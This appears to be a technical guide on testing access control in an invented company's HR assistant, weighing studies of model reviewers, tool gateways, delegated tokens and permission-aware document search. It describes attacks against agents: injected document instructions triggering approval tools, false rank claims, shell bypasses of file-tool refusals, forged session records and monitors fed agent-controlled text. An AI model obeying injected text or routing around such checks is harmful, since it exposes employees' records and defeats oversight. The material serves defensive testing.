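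Qwen3Guard classifies text using a fixed list of harmful content, which doesn't cover unauthorized refunds. Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard as a control, so the fact that it let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests isn't a defect in the product. But a company that puts a content filter in front of its HR assistant and records "guardrail installed" may have done almost nothing about the 22 deny cases, because a request to change Tom's salary contains no harmful content.

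Two configurations made no errors, but 80 error-free results are still compatible with a true error rate of a few per cent. The two performed differently on a larger set of 1,215 requests, taken from published examples for OpenFGA and Cedar. These are policy engines, programs that apply formal rules to decide whether a request is allowed. The engines' decisions served as the correct answers.

Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of these requests. It approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of the 767 lawful ones. Safeguard, which had made no mistakes on the first 160, dropped to 84.2%. It wrongly denied 174 of the lawful requests, almost one in four, but wrongly approved only 12 of the forbidden ones, so a test made up only of forbidden requests would have missed most of its errors. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 69.4% and approved 261 of the forbidden requests.

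Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval let a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard refused to let a user called Diana see an expense she had submitted. The policy makes every submitter an editor and every editor a viewer, but Safeguard did not combine the two rules. A similar mistake in the HR assistant would stop Aisha from seeing her own leave balance.

Qwen3.5-27B generated a median of 2,733 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of these decisions and still didn't quite match the policy engines, which compute the answer exactly. A company whose rules are precise enough for a policy engine has little reason to use a model. A reviewer is more useful where the policy exists only in ordinary language, as in the fifty scenarios.

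Adding another reviewer may help or do harm. Jing and colleagues calculated the effect of requiring every reviewer in a chain to approve. Putting Qwen3.5-27B behind the weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of the weaker model's 261 wrong approvals, but also eight lawful ones. Putting Safeguard behind Qwen3.5-27B removed the one remaining wrong approval, but also 171 lawful ones. A company might accept that loss for salary changes, but probably not for leave balances, which people look up all the time.

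### When a block is not a denial

In another version of the AuthorizationPairs test, Jing and colleagues asked the reviewer to give its decision, the policy's requirements and the evidence for each in a strict machine-readable format. At temperature zero, Qwen3.5-9B then let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, which is a perfect result if only successful attacks are counted.

However, only 10 of the 80 lawful requests went through. In 125 of the 160 cases, the program couldn't read the reviewer's answer, nearly always because of broken formatting, so it stopped the operation. The reviewer correctly denied 22 of the 80 forbidden requests. The program stopped the other 58, like most of the lawful requests, because it couldn't read the answer.

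A block of this kind isn't a correct denial, because it doesn't depend on who is allowed to do what. It also lasts only until somebody fixes the formatting. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, every decision became readable, and 71 of the lawful requests went through while forbidden ones still did not. But in three repeated runs with some randomness, the repaired reviewer let through 6, 0 and 3 forbidden requests, compared with 1, 1 and 2 before the repair. In two of the three runs, the formatting fault had been hiding bad decisions.

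The same caution applies to the HR assistant. In a deny case, an error message counts as a pass only once the tester knows that the system checked whether the request was allowed.

### Prompting, checking and fine-tuning on databases

Jing and colleagues tested reviewers. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for a comparison that includes a rule in the prompt, in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They took two public collections of databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave every database four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read almost nothing. The model received a question in plain English and had to write a database query if the role allowed it, or refuse. A program worked out the right decision from the tables and columns the question needed.

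The researchers compared three methods. In the first, one model received the policy in its prompt and decided whether to refuse. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. In the third, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of permitted and forbidden questions. They scored refusals with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system refuses too much or too little.

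| Model and method | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, policy in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a checking step | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, policy in the prompt | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B, with a checking step | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Checking helped both models here, especially the weaker one. But when the prompt included a few worked examples, checking lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on Spider from 0.83 to 0.78. Fine-tuning gave the best result on the databases that the training examples came from, but much of the advantage disappeared on BIRD. A company that fine-tunes a model on its current roles therefore can't assume that the model will handle new ones.

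Longer policies made all three methods worse. Klisura and colleagues grouped the BIRD policies by length, with averages of about 2,700 characters for the short ones and 22,700 for the long ones. From the short group to the long group, the rate of wrongly granted access rose from 13% to 19% with a policy in the prompt, from 6% to 33% with a checking step, and from 8% to 40% with fine-tuning. These figures need some caution because they conflict with others in the paper. Klisura and colleagues also report that the checking method caught 97% of the requests it should have refused under long policies, which can't be right if it let a third of them through. F1 scores also fell for all three methods, so longer policies probably do reduce accuracy. This matters to companies with hundreds of roles, whose rules could easily fill a long prompt.

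Some of the smaller models' answers began with "Access Denied" but then gave the forbidden query. If the HR assistant did this, Aisha would read a refusal while the application carried out the tool call that followed it.

Klisura and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark of invented organisations in which the model must grant a request in full, in part or not at all. The average F1 over the three answers was 0.29 on the easy requests and 0.20 on the hard ones. A checking step raised these to 0.38 and 0.25. Without that step, the model correctly granted none of the medium and hard requests that deserved full access. They say even the stronger GPT-4.1 had struggled on OrgAccess when several rules interacted.

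Klisura and colleagues themselves tested only small models released by early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The comparison between methods might hold up better, but someone would have to repeat it on current models to find out.

### Building permissions into the model

Some researchers want to build permissions into the model. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary access control decides which information reaches a model but not what the model does with it. Suppose Dana may read a staffing report in which one paragraph mentions why Tom was on sick leave. The company wants the assistant to summarise the report for her without giving the reason. A code check on the whole document can only allow the report to reach the model or block it.

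PERMIT works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. Sun and colleagues compared hidden states with and without a statement of the user's permissions in the prompt. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. They then trained a small correction for each permission level. If h is a hidden state, a matrix R picks out the part that matters for permissions, z = Rh. The correction for the current permission level turns z into z′, and the model continues with

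h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z)

where α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the model stays as it was. The application supplies the permission level, so a user who merely claims a higher rank in the chat doesn't thereby change which correction applies.

Sun and colleagues tested this on medical records with restricted details left in the model's input. Without any rule, two small models disclosed restricted details in about 97% of cases. A rule in the prompt reduced this to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the better version of PERMIT reduced it to 0.0% and 2.5%. It preserved the permitted information about as well as the prompt rule on Llama and much better on Qwen. When the prompts included a false claim to a higher rank or an instruction to ignore the rules, Llama disclosed restricted details in 14.0% of cases with the prompt rule and 1.0% with PERMIT.

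This is the best argument for building permissions into a model, because it compares the two approaches on the same models and records. But the rates under attack come from prompts written in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the refusals might do better. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as an addition to existing access control. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model, like the one with the HR assistant, can't use it.

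Other proposals also rely on the model to enforce permissions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trains models to answer according to the user's role, and *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) makes the permission check part of the reasoning that leads to the answer. *LLMAC* (2026) goes furthest and proposes a language model as the single layer that makes, enforces and explains access decisions. Explanations would help staff who can't see why the assistant refused them, but a code check can also explain a refusal by naming the cell of the matrix it applied.

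### The objection from near-perfect scores

Defenders of model-based control can reply that most of these failures come from weak or outdated models. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that a company could run itself, made no errors on 160 requests and one wrong approval on another 448. Hand-written checks fail too, and developers often forget the object-level ones. On this view, a good model reviewer may already be safer than the code an average company would write.

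This is partly right. If the HR assistant's code has no object-level checks, a reviewer as accurate as Qwen3.5-27B would be a big improvement. A 2024 model's failures also don't settle whether a language model can enforce a role boundary.

The scores, however, measure how well a model judges an honestly stated policy and set of facts. The researchers wrote or selected everything the reviewer read, and nobody was trying to mislead it. In the HR assistant, some of that text would come from the person asking or from a document someone else wrote. If Aisha writes that Dana has delegated leave approval to her, the reviewer must treat this as a claim, not as evidence. A model could judge every honestly described case correctly and still accept a false description. Jing and colleagues tested single decisions, with no attacker varying the wording, so we can't tell from their results how often this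 would happen.

This reply points to a missing test, not an observed failure, which weakens it. Sun and colleagues did test false claims of rank, but on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A strong recent reviewer might do well against a persistent attacker, and running AuthorizationPairs with one would be a good way to find out.

The good scores also depend on settings that an administrator may change for other reasons. Qwen3.5-27B made no errors when it reasoned before answering. When Jing and colleagues turned reasoning off, used somewhat different sampling settings and asked for a bare decision, it let through 1, 0 and 2 forbidden requests in three runs. With the repaired format it let through none, but it wrongly denied five or six permitted requests in each run. A company that switched off reasoning to save money could therefore weaken its access control without changing any permissions.

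*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker fully controls the model's output, so its analysis doesn't depend on how good the model is. It examines whether the identity and authorization checks outside the model still confine the damage. Under this assumption, a rule in the prompt gives no protection, and a reviewer helps only if the attacker hasn't misled it as well. A code check still works, because the code gives the model only Aisha's access in her conversation, whatever the model writes.

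Even a correct code check can't prevent all harm. Text injected into Dana's conversation could still get Tom's leave approved, because Dana is allowed to approve it. The developer may also have written the check incorrectly, but a faulty check usually fails the same way every time, so a tester who tries the right cell can find the fault with one direct call, and the developer can fix it.

### What to record for each design

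When testing a rule in the prompt, the tester should record the model's version, the full standing instructions, the temperature and whether the model reasons before answering, since changing any of these may change the result. For each cell, the tester should also record the number of wordings, attempts and failures, and report a finding such as "Aisha obtained Tom's record in 2 of 60 attempts" rather than just "passed". The tester should log the tool calls, the state of the database and the result of the direct call for the same cell alongside these figures.

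When a second model acts as reviewer, the tester needs the same details about that model, along with a list of what it reads and who can write each part. The tester should record each request as a correct approval, a correct denial, a wrong approval, a false denial or no usable decision, and keep the individual results because totals can hide new failures. When Jing and colleagues replaced the bare decision with the repaired format at temperature zero, 13 more lawful requests went through, but two that had worked before failed, including a routine refund under a valid delegation. They recommend choosing in advance a set of lawful requests that must still go through after any change to the guardrail. The HR assistant's 14 allow cells are an obvious choice for this set.

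The tester should record where a check in code is enforced, which routes to the data pass through it, and which version of the matrix it applies. One direct call for each allow and deny case normally gives a definite result, and the tester needs to repeat it only when the code, the roles or the data behind them change. The tester should also record where the code gets the user's identity and role. If the model wrote the role into the tool call, the check still depends on the model, and the tester should report it as a rule in the prompt.

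## Testing tool permissions and the identity behind each tool call

After the code takes Aisha's identity from her session and looks up the right cell of the matrix, it still has to pass her request to the HR database. It connects with a credential (a password, key or token that identifies the connecting account). The tester needs to know which account the code uses, because that determines how much harm a missing or faulty check can do.

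### Whose authority a tool call carries

The company could connect the assistant to the database in three ways. It could pass on the user's authority, so that the database applies Dana's permissions when Dana asks. It could give the assistant its own account. Or it could have the assistant share a service account (a login for software) with other programs, such as the payroll export.

An assistant with its own account needs every permission that any of its users needs. In each of the HR assistant's 22 deny cases, someone else in the company is allowed to do what the user is not. Tom can't approve his own leave, but Dana can, and Ruth can't raise her own salary, but Sam can. The assistant's account therefore has permission for all of these actions, and the database will accept every forbidden call that gets past the code in front of it. A shared service account is worse, because it also has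 whatever permissions the payroll export needs, and the database log doesn't show which program made a change.

Passing on the user's authority avoids this, but many people do it by giving the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, calls this common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary, explains that a log may then show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or the agent did it. The agent can also do everything the employee can, even if its task involves only one record.

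Who can talk to the agent also matters. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports four recurring failures that the company's AI Red Team, its in-house group of attackers, found in six months of assessments: missing access control on the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys that the agent could read in plain text. The team calls missing access control the most common. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone authorized on the internal network. If Ruth had such an agent, Tom could ask it to change his salary, and the database would record the change as hers.

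NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents the team assessed or how many had each failure, so the list is useful as a checklist but can't show how common these failures are elsewhere.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong when a program acts for other people. A compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company that ran the computer kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

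A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the HR assistant, the deputy is the code that carries out tool calls. Suppose Tom asks for a raise and the model produces a call to the salary tool. If the developer forgot the role check, the code connects to the database with the assistant's account, and the database checks whether that account may change salaries. The account has that permission, so the database changes Tom's salary.

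Hardy's user controlled only a file name, but the assistant's model writes the whole tool call, using text that may come from several people. An outsider with no account might therefore get the salary tool to run if their document ends up in Ruth's conversation.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names an object and carries permission to use it. To choose an output file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, and the user had none for the billing records. Delegated credentials use much the same idea.

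### Credentials for one user and one task

A delegated credential lets a program act for a user within stated limits. The program receives a token instead of the user's password and presents that token with each request. NIST recommends building on existing protocols, including OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated credentials. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them. The HR database could then record that the assistant looked up Tom's balance on Dana's behalf.

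Let P(x) be the set of operations and records that x permits. With a well-designed token, a tool call should have only the authority

A = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

so the user, the agent and the task must all permit it. Suppose Dana asks only for Tom's leave balance. She may also approve his leave, and the assistant has a tool for that, but this task needs only the lookup. If an instruction hidden in the leave policy makes the model call the approval tool, the token won't cover the call. A check on Dana's role alone would let it through.

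This protection depends on who defines the task. If the model chooses the token's limits after reading the leave policy, the hidden instruction can widen them too. The tester should find out whether fixed code, the user or the model sets the limits. An open-ended request also weakens the protection. If Dana asks the assistant to "sort out my team's holidays", the task needs lookup and approval for everyone on her team.

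A token can be limited by time and by service as well as by operation. A short-lived token stops working after a few minutes, and an audience-restricted token works only at a named service, so a token for the HR database won't work at the bank. NIST also recommends tokens that work only if the sender can prove it holds a secret key. Ordinary bearer tokens work for anyone who has them, and a static API key usually gives broad access as well. NIST says the means to issue tightly limited tokens already exist, although the standards need further development for agents.

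In October, NIST followed the post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. The system should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and keep a record the agent can't alter. NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege (no more access than the task needs), policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

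Testers can compare a design with the tenets but can't certify a product against them. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and it has yet to publish its planned practice guide with worked examples. In February, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, was still asking how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

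### Listing the tools and their accounts

The test starts with a list of every tool the assistant can call and the credential each one uses. The tester should get the list from the running system as well as the documentation, because developers may have left in a test tool or an old version. For the HR assistant's four tools, the list should look like this.

| Tool | Database access it needs | Roles that may use it |
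|---|---|---|
| Look up leave balance | Read leave balances | Employee, manager, HR officer |
| Read personnel record | Read personnel records | Employee, manager, HR officer |
| Approve leave | Read balances, write approvals | Manager |
| Change salary | Write salaries | HR officer |

The tester then compares the middle column with the access each credential has. If all four tools share one account, the balance tool can write salaries, so a flaw in the simplest tool could change someone's pay. The tester should report any excess access even if no forbidden call succeeds, because it shows what a later mistake could affect.

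The list goes out of date quickly. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its authorization stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organization, lists this as a risk specific to agents. A company that adds a tool should therefore repeat the comparison, even if it hasn't changed any roles.

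### Comparing visible tools with permitted tools

Many AI applications discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The application requests a list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's input. A gateway, a program between the application and the tools, can shorten the list to suit the user's role.

The HR assistant has three roles and four tools, which make 12 combinations. The policy permits eight of these, and the gateway should hide the other four. The tester signs in with each role, saves the list of tools that reaches the model and compares it with the table.

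Uppala measured the effect of hiding tools. He built a registry of 507 tools, modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool from a domain outside its role. For example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an analytics agent for a refund. In each task, the model chose among 71 to 182 tools. Uppala ran the tasks with no rule, with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest, and with a gateway (he calls it a proxy) that removed forbidden tools from the model's list.

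The table shows how often each model selected a forbidden tool, first with no rule and then with the list in the prompt. Each type of request has 50 tasks.

| Type of request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the forbidden operation | 52% / 34% | 62% / 6% | 58% / 12% |
| Implies it without naming it | 52% / 58% | 82% / 6% | 82% / 12% |
| Claims a higher rank | 56% / 34% | 84% / 4% | 96% / 22% |
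| Leads up to it with a harmless step | 34% / 22% | 36% / 0% | 38% / 0% |
| All 200 tasks | 48.5% / 37.0% | 66.0% / 4.0% | 68.5% / 11.5% |

With the gateway, the rate was 0% for every model. In a local test, the gateway added a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to each request for the tool list.

The figures with no rule are weak evidence about obedience, because nobody had told the models which tools were off limits. They mostly show that a model picks the tool that fits the request. In the results, models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases in these runs without instructions, but the paper's abstract attributes that range to models explicitly instructed not to choose them. The fair comparison is between the 4.0–37.0% with a list in the prompt and the 0% with the gateway.

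The range for the prompt comes from limited testing. One researcher wrote all the tasks and used one prompt template. Two of the models are small open ones from 2024, and the third is a small commercial model from 2025. Uppala also forced the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't decline. In a separate run, he gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy and let them make no call. With the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of these requests. The requests were not the tempting tasks from the main experiment, but the result suggests that the model's 11.5% there would be lower in a product that lets it decline. Qwen made no call for only 35%, so forced choice probably explains less of its result.

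The 0% follows from the experiment's design, because a model can't select a tool from a list that doesn't contain it. The result still supports hiding tools, as long as the gateway has the right role and the right list, but it isn't evidence that a particular company's gateway has either.

Hiding tools affected each model's ordinary work differently. On 140 permitted requests, moving from the prompt to the gateway raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala says the gateway didn't block any permitted call, so the difference came from how the models chose among fewer tools. A company should therefore rerun its allow cases after it shortens the tool list.

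For the HR assistant, hiding the four forbidden combinations covers the 12 deny cases that need only a function-level check. The other 10 still need a check on each call, because the gateway can't hide a tool that the role needs for some records.

### Sending forbidden calls without the model

Next, the tester sends tool calls straight to the gateway, using each role's session. This run should cover all 22 deny cases, including the 12 that involve hidden tools. The gateway should refuse calls to hidden tools because injected text can contain a tool's name. Uppala's gateway checks again at this point for that reason.

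The tester then repeats an allowed call three times: with no token, with an expired token, and with a token issued for another service. All three calls should fail. The tester can also sign in as Tom and name Dana as the requester inside the tool call. If the result changes, the gateway is taking the user's identity from text that the model writes.

The gateway only helps if every route to the data passes through it, so the tester also tries to reach each tool's server directly from the application's machine. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. They compared agents with operating systems, using a list of 116 operating-system mechanisms drawn from textbooks. They then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI to test 25 mechanisms whose enforcement was unclear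 from the documentation. The experiments confirmed the initial analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict for 2.

Li and colleagues found that the access checks sat in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell, a tool that runs typed commands. They tested whether each boundary holds but didn't measure how often attacks succeed. For a tester, one working bypass is enough to show that a check doesn't protect the file.

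A tool that runs commands or code can do whatever its account can do, which makes the agent's tool list almost meaningless. NVIDIA's team rates code execution as the most damaging risk in an agent that other people can reach. It warns that a list of approved commands gives limited protection, because ordinary commands that install packages or run tests can also run an attacker's code. The HR assistant has no such tool, but if the company added one to chart absences, the tester would have to check what the chart code could reach as well as whether the charts were correct.

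### Changing the parameters and the records

A tool call contains parameters, such as the employee's number and the new salary. For each of the 10 object-level deny cases, the tester changes only the record and keeps the same tool and session. The call should succeed with Aisha's own number and fail with Tom's. The tester also tries a missing number, a request for a whole department, and a list that mixes Aisha's record with Tom's, because the code may check only the first record in a list and then return all of them.

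The tester should also check which amounts each tool accepts. If the company limits raises to 10%, the salary tool should reject an 11% raise, a negative number or a figure in the wrong currency. The tester compares the database before and after each rejected request to confirm that it hasn't changed.

The tester should read the tool's raw output instead of relying on the assistant's reply. If the leave tool returns Tom's balance and the reason for his last absence, the assistant might mention only the balance. But the reason is now in the model's input, and Dana's next question could lead the assistant to reveal it.

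*Subjects, Not Authors* reports that the values of protected fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases when the prompt told the model how to handle those fields. When code filtered the output of each tool call, this fell to 0 of 105. But sensitive values outside the named fields still reached the model in 7 of 7 cases. Similarly, the HR assistant could remove the "reason for absence" field and still return a free-text note that mentions Tom's operation. The test records should therefore include sensitive facts in notes and attachments as well as in the obvious fields.

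### Sequences of permitted calls

Calls that the policy permits individually can combine to produce a result it forbids. Suppose a second HR officer must confirm any raise above 5%. Ruth raises Tom's salary by 4% and then by 4% again. Neither call needs confirmation, but together they raise his pay by 8.16%. Or suppose Tom has five days of leave left, and the approval tool checks each request against his balance but deducts the days only when the leave begins. Dana could then approve two separate five-day requests.

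A new tool lets the assistant combine actions in new ways. If the company gave the assistant an email tool, Ruth could use the assistant to read a disciplinary letter and to send a message, and she is allowed to do both. An instruction hidden in another document might make the assistant combine the two and send the letter outside the company.

*Subjects, Not Authors* lists this kind of failure as a threat that its design doesn't address. It explains that software that judges each action separately, with no memory of earlier ones, can't detect a plan. The paper adds that this threat probably matters most, because planning agents break goals into permitted steps.

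A tester can't try every sequence of tool calls. Four tools and six test records make 24 possible calls, even without varying the amounts, and 24³ = 13,824 sequences of three. It is more practical to start from the results the company wants to prevent, such as a large raise without confirmation, and work out which permitted calls could produce them. The tester then sends those calls directly, in order. A reliable fix usually needs code that keeps a running total or a record of what has already been read in the conversation.

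Passing the test covers only the sequences of tool calls the tester thought to try. A tester who knows how the HR department works may therefore find more problems in this part of the test than a tester who knows a lot about language models.

### Sub-agents and approval steps

Some agents start sub-agents, which are additional model sessions that each handle part of a task. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions in the coding agents they tested. If the HR assistant worked this way, a sub-agent that Dana's request started only to summarise the leave policy could also approve leave. It would have far more authority than its task needed while reading documents that other people wrote.

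The tester should find out which credential the sub-agent receives and use it to send calls outside the sub-agent's task. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in progress, as one way to narrow authority at each step of such a chain. A sub-agent can also have the opposite fault and run under an account with more access than its parent has. Uppala says his gateway doesn't defend against this.

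Narrow credentials don't control what agents pass to each other. A parent agent with permission to read Tom's record can include the record's contents in its instructions to a sub-agent that lacks that permission. *Subjects, Not Authors* leaves this problem open too. The tester can at least check for this by placing a recognisable invented fact in Tom's record and searching the sub-agent's input for it.

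Many companies add an approval step, in which a person confirms an action before the software carries it out. The tester should try the following:

- Send the call directly, without any approval.
- Approve one salary change, then alter the amount before the call runs.
- Approve a change as someone who has no right to approve it.
- Compare the approval screen with the actual call.

The last comparison matters because the model may have written the summary that the approver reads. If Ruth sees "routine update to Tom's record" and the call doubles his salary, her approval means little. Some products use a second model instead of a person. Li and colleagues found that, in the coding agents, this monitor receives text that the agent controls.

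Frequent approval requests also wear people out. NIST compares this to attacks that flood someone with login prompts until they accept one without looking, and warns that if an agent asks too often, its users will learn to click "allow". The tester should therefore count how many approvals a normal working day produces, because an approval step that works in a test with three requests may be useless when an HR officer gets 150 a day.

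The tester should also check what the assistant can ask users for. MCP has a feature called elicitation that lets software request more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol's guidance warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

### Revocation and logs

Suppose Dana stops being a manager at 10:00. If her session received a one-hour token at 9:59 and the gateway checks only the expiry time, the assistant can keep approving leave in her name until 10:59. With a five-minute token, it can do so only until 10:04. If the gateway looks up her current role on every call, she loses access immediately. To measure this delay, the tester removes the role mid-conversation and repeats a call that the role allowed until the gateway refuses it.

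The service that receives the token should check the expiry time against its own clock. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents accepted a time returned by a tool, so the time an agent uses isn't good evidence that a token is still valid.

Work already in progress needs a separate test, because in the coding agents a stop command could report success while the underlying process kept running. The tester should start a long task, revoke the credential, stop the task and then watch the database for further changes. The tester should also try the credential of any assistant the company has retired, since Kantara's list of risks includes identities left behind after an agent is gone and unused credentials that still work.

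Finally, the tester checks the logs against calls with known results. If the tester sent one direct call for each cell of the matrix, the log should contain 36 entries, with 14 approvals and 22 refusals. Each entry should list the user, the agent, the tool, the record, the decision and anyone who approved the call. If the refusals are missing, nobody will notice an employee who tries one colleague's record after another.

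The agent's transcript can't replace this log. Li and colleagues note that coding agents write their own audit logs, and that all three agents loaded a forged record as a user's message when they resumed a session. A transcript in which Dana asks for Tom's leave to be approved therefore doesn't prove she asked. The gateway and the database should keep separate entries, and the tester should try to edit or delete an entry with the assistant's credential.

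## Testing access to retrieved documents and stored memory

The access matrix covers the HR assistant's four tools but not its document search, which needs its own rows. All three roles may read the leave policy, but only HR officers may read disciplinary letters, so these rows add four allow cells and two deny cases.

The assistant searches a copy of the company's shared drive. Every file on the drive has an access list, a record of who may open it, but the copy may not have these lists. The assistant may therefore not follow these rules, even if the company expects the drive to enforce them.

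### How the copy loses its access lists

A document goes through five steps before it reaches the model, and its access list can be lost or stop working at any of them.

1. Ingestion: a program copies files from the drive. It usually runs under an account that can read everything, so the drive never refuses it a file. If it copies only the text, the later steps have no access list to check.
2. Splitting: software cuts each file into passages so that a search can return just the relevant part. Every passage needs its own copy of the file's access list.
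3. Indexing: a model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index stores the vector, the text and perhaps the access list. After this, someone can change the list on the drive without changing the one in the index.
4. Search: the software converts the user's question into a vector too and finds the nearest passages. The distance between two vectors doesn't depend on who is asking.
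5. Insertion: the application adds the passages to the prompt, where a forbidden passage looks the same as a permitted one.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the requirement for a safe search as

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ ∧ P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the set of documents, q the question, u the user, θ a minimum relevance and P the access policy. A search that ranks passages only by similarity applies the first condition and ignores the second.

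OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes two ways to filter search results before the model receives them. The software can check each result against the user's permissions, or it can fetch the list of documents the user may read and keep only the results on that list.

Filtering after the search can leave users without an answer, however. If the five nearest passages all come from disciplinary letters, the filter removes all five, and Aisha gets nothing even though the leave policy was sixth. Arceo and Narsing found that the share of relevant passages still appearing in the top five fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 0.2% in an index of 50,000. Databases that filter during the search avoid this problem, as do separate indexes for each role. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes, however, that with separate indexes the company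 must store a passage shared by m roles m times. A tester should record a missing permitted document as a false denial.

The company also has to decide what happens to a passage with no access list. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested a permission filter. It blocked unauthorized documents as long as every document had a label. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone, word-for-word copying of protected text reappeared at a rate of 9.4% to 12.5%. The tester can check for this by adding a file without an access list and confirming that no ordinary user's search returns it.

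### When a forbidden passage reaches the model

Suppose Aisha asks about lateness and the search returns a passage from a disciplinary letter about Tom. The assistant replies that it can't discuss other employees. OWASP still counts this as a failed test, because the passage has already left the part of the system where the company's access rules apply. The application has sent it to the provider that runs the model, and it may remain in the logs and the rest of the conversation.

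Sibo Liu (2026) argues in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* that scoring a model's answer can't detect a forbidden fact in its input, since the model can still answer acceptably. The tester therefore needs to save the full text that the application sends to the model.

The experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues shows that filtering replies may help little. The filter removed any short sequence of words that matched the protected source. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, copying of longer passages fell to zero. But an automated attacker that could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. It had recovered only 3.3% after one question, so a tester who asked only once would have missed most of the leak. A larger model might reveal less, but the company would again be relying on the model's refusals.

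Tom has suffered less harm if Aisha never sees the letter, which is a reason to rate the finding as less severe. The test has still failed. The report could say that the search run for Aisha returned Tom's letter in 20 of 20 attempts and that the assistant revealed its contents in none of its 20 replies.

### Searching the index as each user

OWASP tells testers to query the index directly with the credentials of different users and tenants, and to compare the results with the source system's access lists. Tenants are customers or departments that share a system but must not see each other's data. For the HR assistant, the tester puts an invented disciplinary letter on the drive and waits for the normal ingestion program to index it, because adding the letter by hand would skip the steps where the access list may be lost.

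The tester then searches as Tom, Dana and Ruth, using words from the letter. Only Ruth's search should return the letter, and her result also confirms that the search can find it. The tester should save every passage returned, including those ranked low, and look up each one on the drive.

Shared conversations need a separate test. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the access check must cover every user in the interaction. If Ruth and Dana use the assistant in the same group chat, Ruth's permission to read the letter isn't enough, because Dana will see the answer too.

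OWASP also recommends forging the source, author or date attached to a passage to see whether this makes the system more likely to rely on it. The tester could upload an invented leave rule twice, once with "HR department" in the author field, and compare the assistant's answers. If the assistant follows the rule only when the field says "HR department", anyone who can edit that field can change what the assistant tells employees about their leave. The application should take the author from the drive's record of who uploaded the file.

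### A letter that moved

Ruth saves a disciplinary letter about Tom in a folder that all staff can read. That night, the ingestion program indexes it with the label "all staff". In the morning Ruth notices her mistake and moves the letter to a folder that only HR can open, so Aisha can no longer open it on the drive.

But this ingestion program looks only for new and edited files. Moving the letter didn't change its text, so its passages stay in the index with the old label. When Aisha asks what happens to people who are often late, the search returns Tom's letter.

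| Test | What the tester does | Does it find the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Network test | Tries to reach the drive and the index server from the office network | No, because every connection works as intended |
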